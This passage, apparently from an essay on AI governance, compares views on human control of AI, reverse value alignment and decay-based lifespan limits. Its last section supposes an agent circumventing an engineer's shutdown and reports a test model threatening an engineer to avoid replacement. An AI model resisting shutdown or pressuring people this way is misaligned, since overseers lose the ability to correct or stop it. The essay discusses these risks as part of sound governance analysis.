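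Their best evidence for keeping people in charge is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when, they argue, disaster was avoided partly because individuals at sea and in the air followed their own judgment at the critical moment. But human judgment helps only where people have the authority to overrule the system. The guard who checked health codes had an inner life too, and could still turn away an old man without a phone.

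Tang and Pang's position on responsibility is stronger than Wu's. If a speed bump is an actor, Wu needs a further reason to hold the highway department responsible rather than the bump.

In *The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Cugurullo (2026) argues that the real problem with AI is that a few powerful interests control how it is made and spread, through undemocratic political decisions. He calls the idea that AI is escaping human control a myth that treats machines as human-like and autonomous. He thinks citizens should take part in value alignment, the effort to make AI follow human values, and should have a chance to stop a system from being developed at all.

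The Zhengzhou case supports him, since nothing there was out of control. It also shows a danger in Wu's calling the algorithm an actor, which officials could use to avoid blame. Wu could answer that companies and officials also belong to the network, and that tracing it is how to find them. That is a fair reply, provided that someone traces the network and then says who is to blame.

Cugurullo wrongly treats the two dangers as alternatives. A company can own a system, decide alone how to use it, and still be unable to predict what it will do. The claim that loss of control is a myth was easier to defend when his article first appeared in English in 2024, before companies let AI agents work for hours unattended.

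UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham took nearly the opposite view in November 2026, holding that humans must always keep control of AI. Wu's readers might see the adversarial model in this, but people can control something without competing with it, as an engineer does when inspecting a bridge. Human control is worth insisting on, but Burnham's principle leaves open Cugurullo's question of which humans have it. Humans controlled the health codes throughout, and that did not help the depositors in Zhengzhou.

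### Two subjects in balance

Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, come closest to explaining what rejecting a human-centered view would mean for institutions. They think value alignment fails because people treat it as a one-way transfer from master to tool, when values may also flow the other way. They call this "reverse value alignment". It begins when people accept a system as aligned because it looks aligned, sometimes encouraged by companies that market untested products as ethical. People then come to depend on the system, adapt their questions and habits of thought to it, and eventually give priority to whatever a machine can calculate. Like Hegel's master, they remain in charge in name but depend on what serves them.

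As a remedy, they propose a "human-AI dual-subject" structure. They would include AI in the chain of social responsibility, where it could face supervision and even sanctions. They would also test whether humans and AI keep the same intentions in cooperation and conflict. They want AI to learn through robot bodies as well, because they think people acquire values partly through their senses. Finally, they would make AI finite, as people are, by limiting its lifespan, abilities, resources and social influence.

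The lifespan limit relies on a decay function, a rule that shrinks a system's performance or decision weight over time. As an illustration not taken from the source, a weight that halves every six months is w(t) = 2^(−t/6), with t in months. It falls to 25% after a year and about 6% after two. Making performance decay could be dangerous, because a hospital might keep using a system as it got worse. It makes more sense to apply the decay to permission, so that a system loses its authority to act unless people renew it.

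This balance is odd because one subject sets the other's lifespan, computing power and sphere of influence, while the other has no comparable power in return. Sun and Wang more or less concede this by saying that equality of status can exist only as an idea and that present systems are at most "quasi-subjects". Their concrete measures are forms of human control, and Burnham could accept most of them. The idea of two subjects mainly adds the sanctions, which could backfire by giving a company something other than itself to blame.

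The dual structure keeps the adversarial model's division into two sides, although it seeks a balance between them. Wu's actor-networks include many parties, such as owners, officials, data workers and people without phones, and there is no reason to expect all the humans to be on the same side. The network is clearly the better description of the health codes, but Sun and Wang propose measures that a regulator could try, which Wu's abstract does not.

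### If the machine does not share the attitude

A capable system might act against people regardless of their attitude toward it. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep a service running and gives it control of the servers. An engineer who tries to shut the agent down is an obstacle to that task. The agent could work around the engineer without hating humans or wanting to rule them.

Sun and Wang cite two findings from 2025 that make this more than a thought experiment. Anthropic reported that, in a staged test, a model had threatened an engineer to avoid being replaced. Betley and colleagues found that training an apparently well-aligned model on a narrow coding task could make it behave badly in general. Neither result depended on whether people regarded the model as a rival. The first also counts against Sun and Wang's own remedy of a built-in expiry date, since a system that resists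 replacement may resist that too.

Denying that machines are subjects does not help either. As Wang Xingfu argues, once a system can do what people do and also what they cannot, whether it is conscious matters much less than whether people have made something that can escape their control. Wu's framework supports the same conclusion, since an actor without purposes can still do harm.

Wu does not answer this in the 2019 and 2022 abstracts or in his 2023 remarks. He could best answer indirectly, by arguing that companies and governments will hurry if they see AI as something one side must master first, and that developers in a hurry test less. Wang Xingfu, who worries about the race between large companies to build their own models, borrows the German critic Walter Benjamin's image of a burning fuse that someone must cut before the spark reaches the dynamite. Giving up the language of mastery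 might make it easier to intervene in time.

But the rivalry that drives such a race is mostly between companies and between states, and each can fear the others without believing anything about humans and machines. A change of attitude could affect how carefully people build a system, but once it is running, safety depends on what the system does and whether anyone can stop it.
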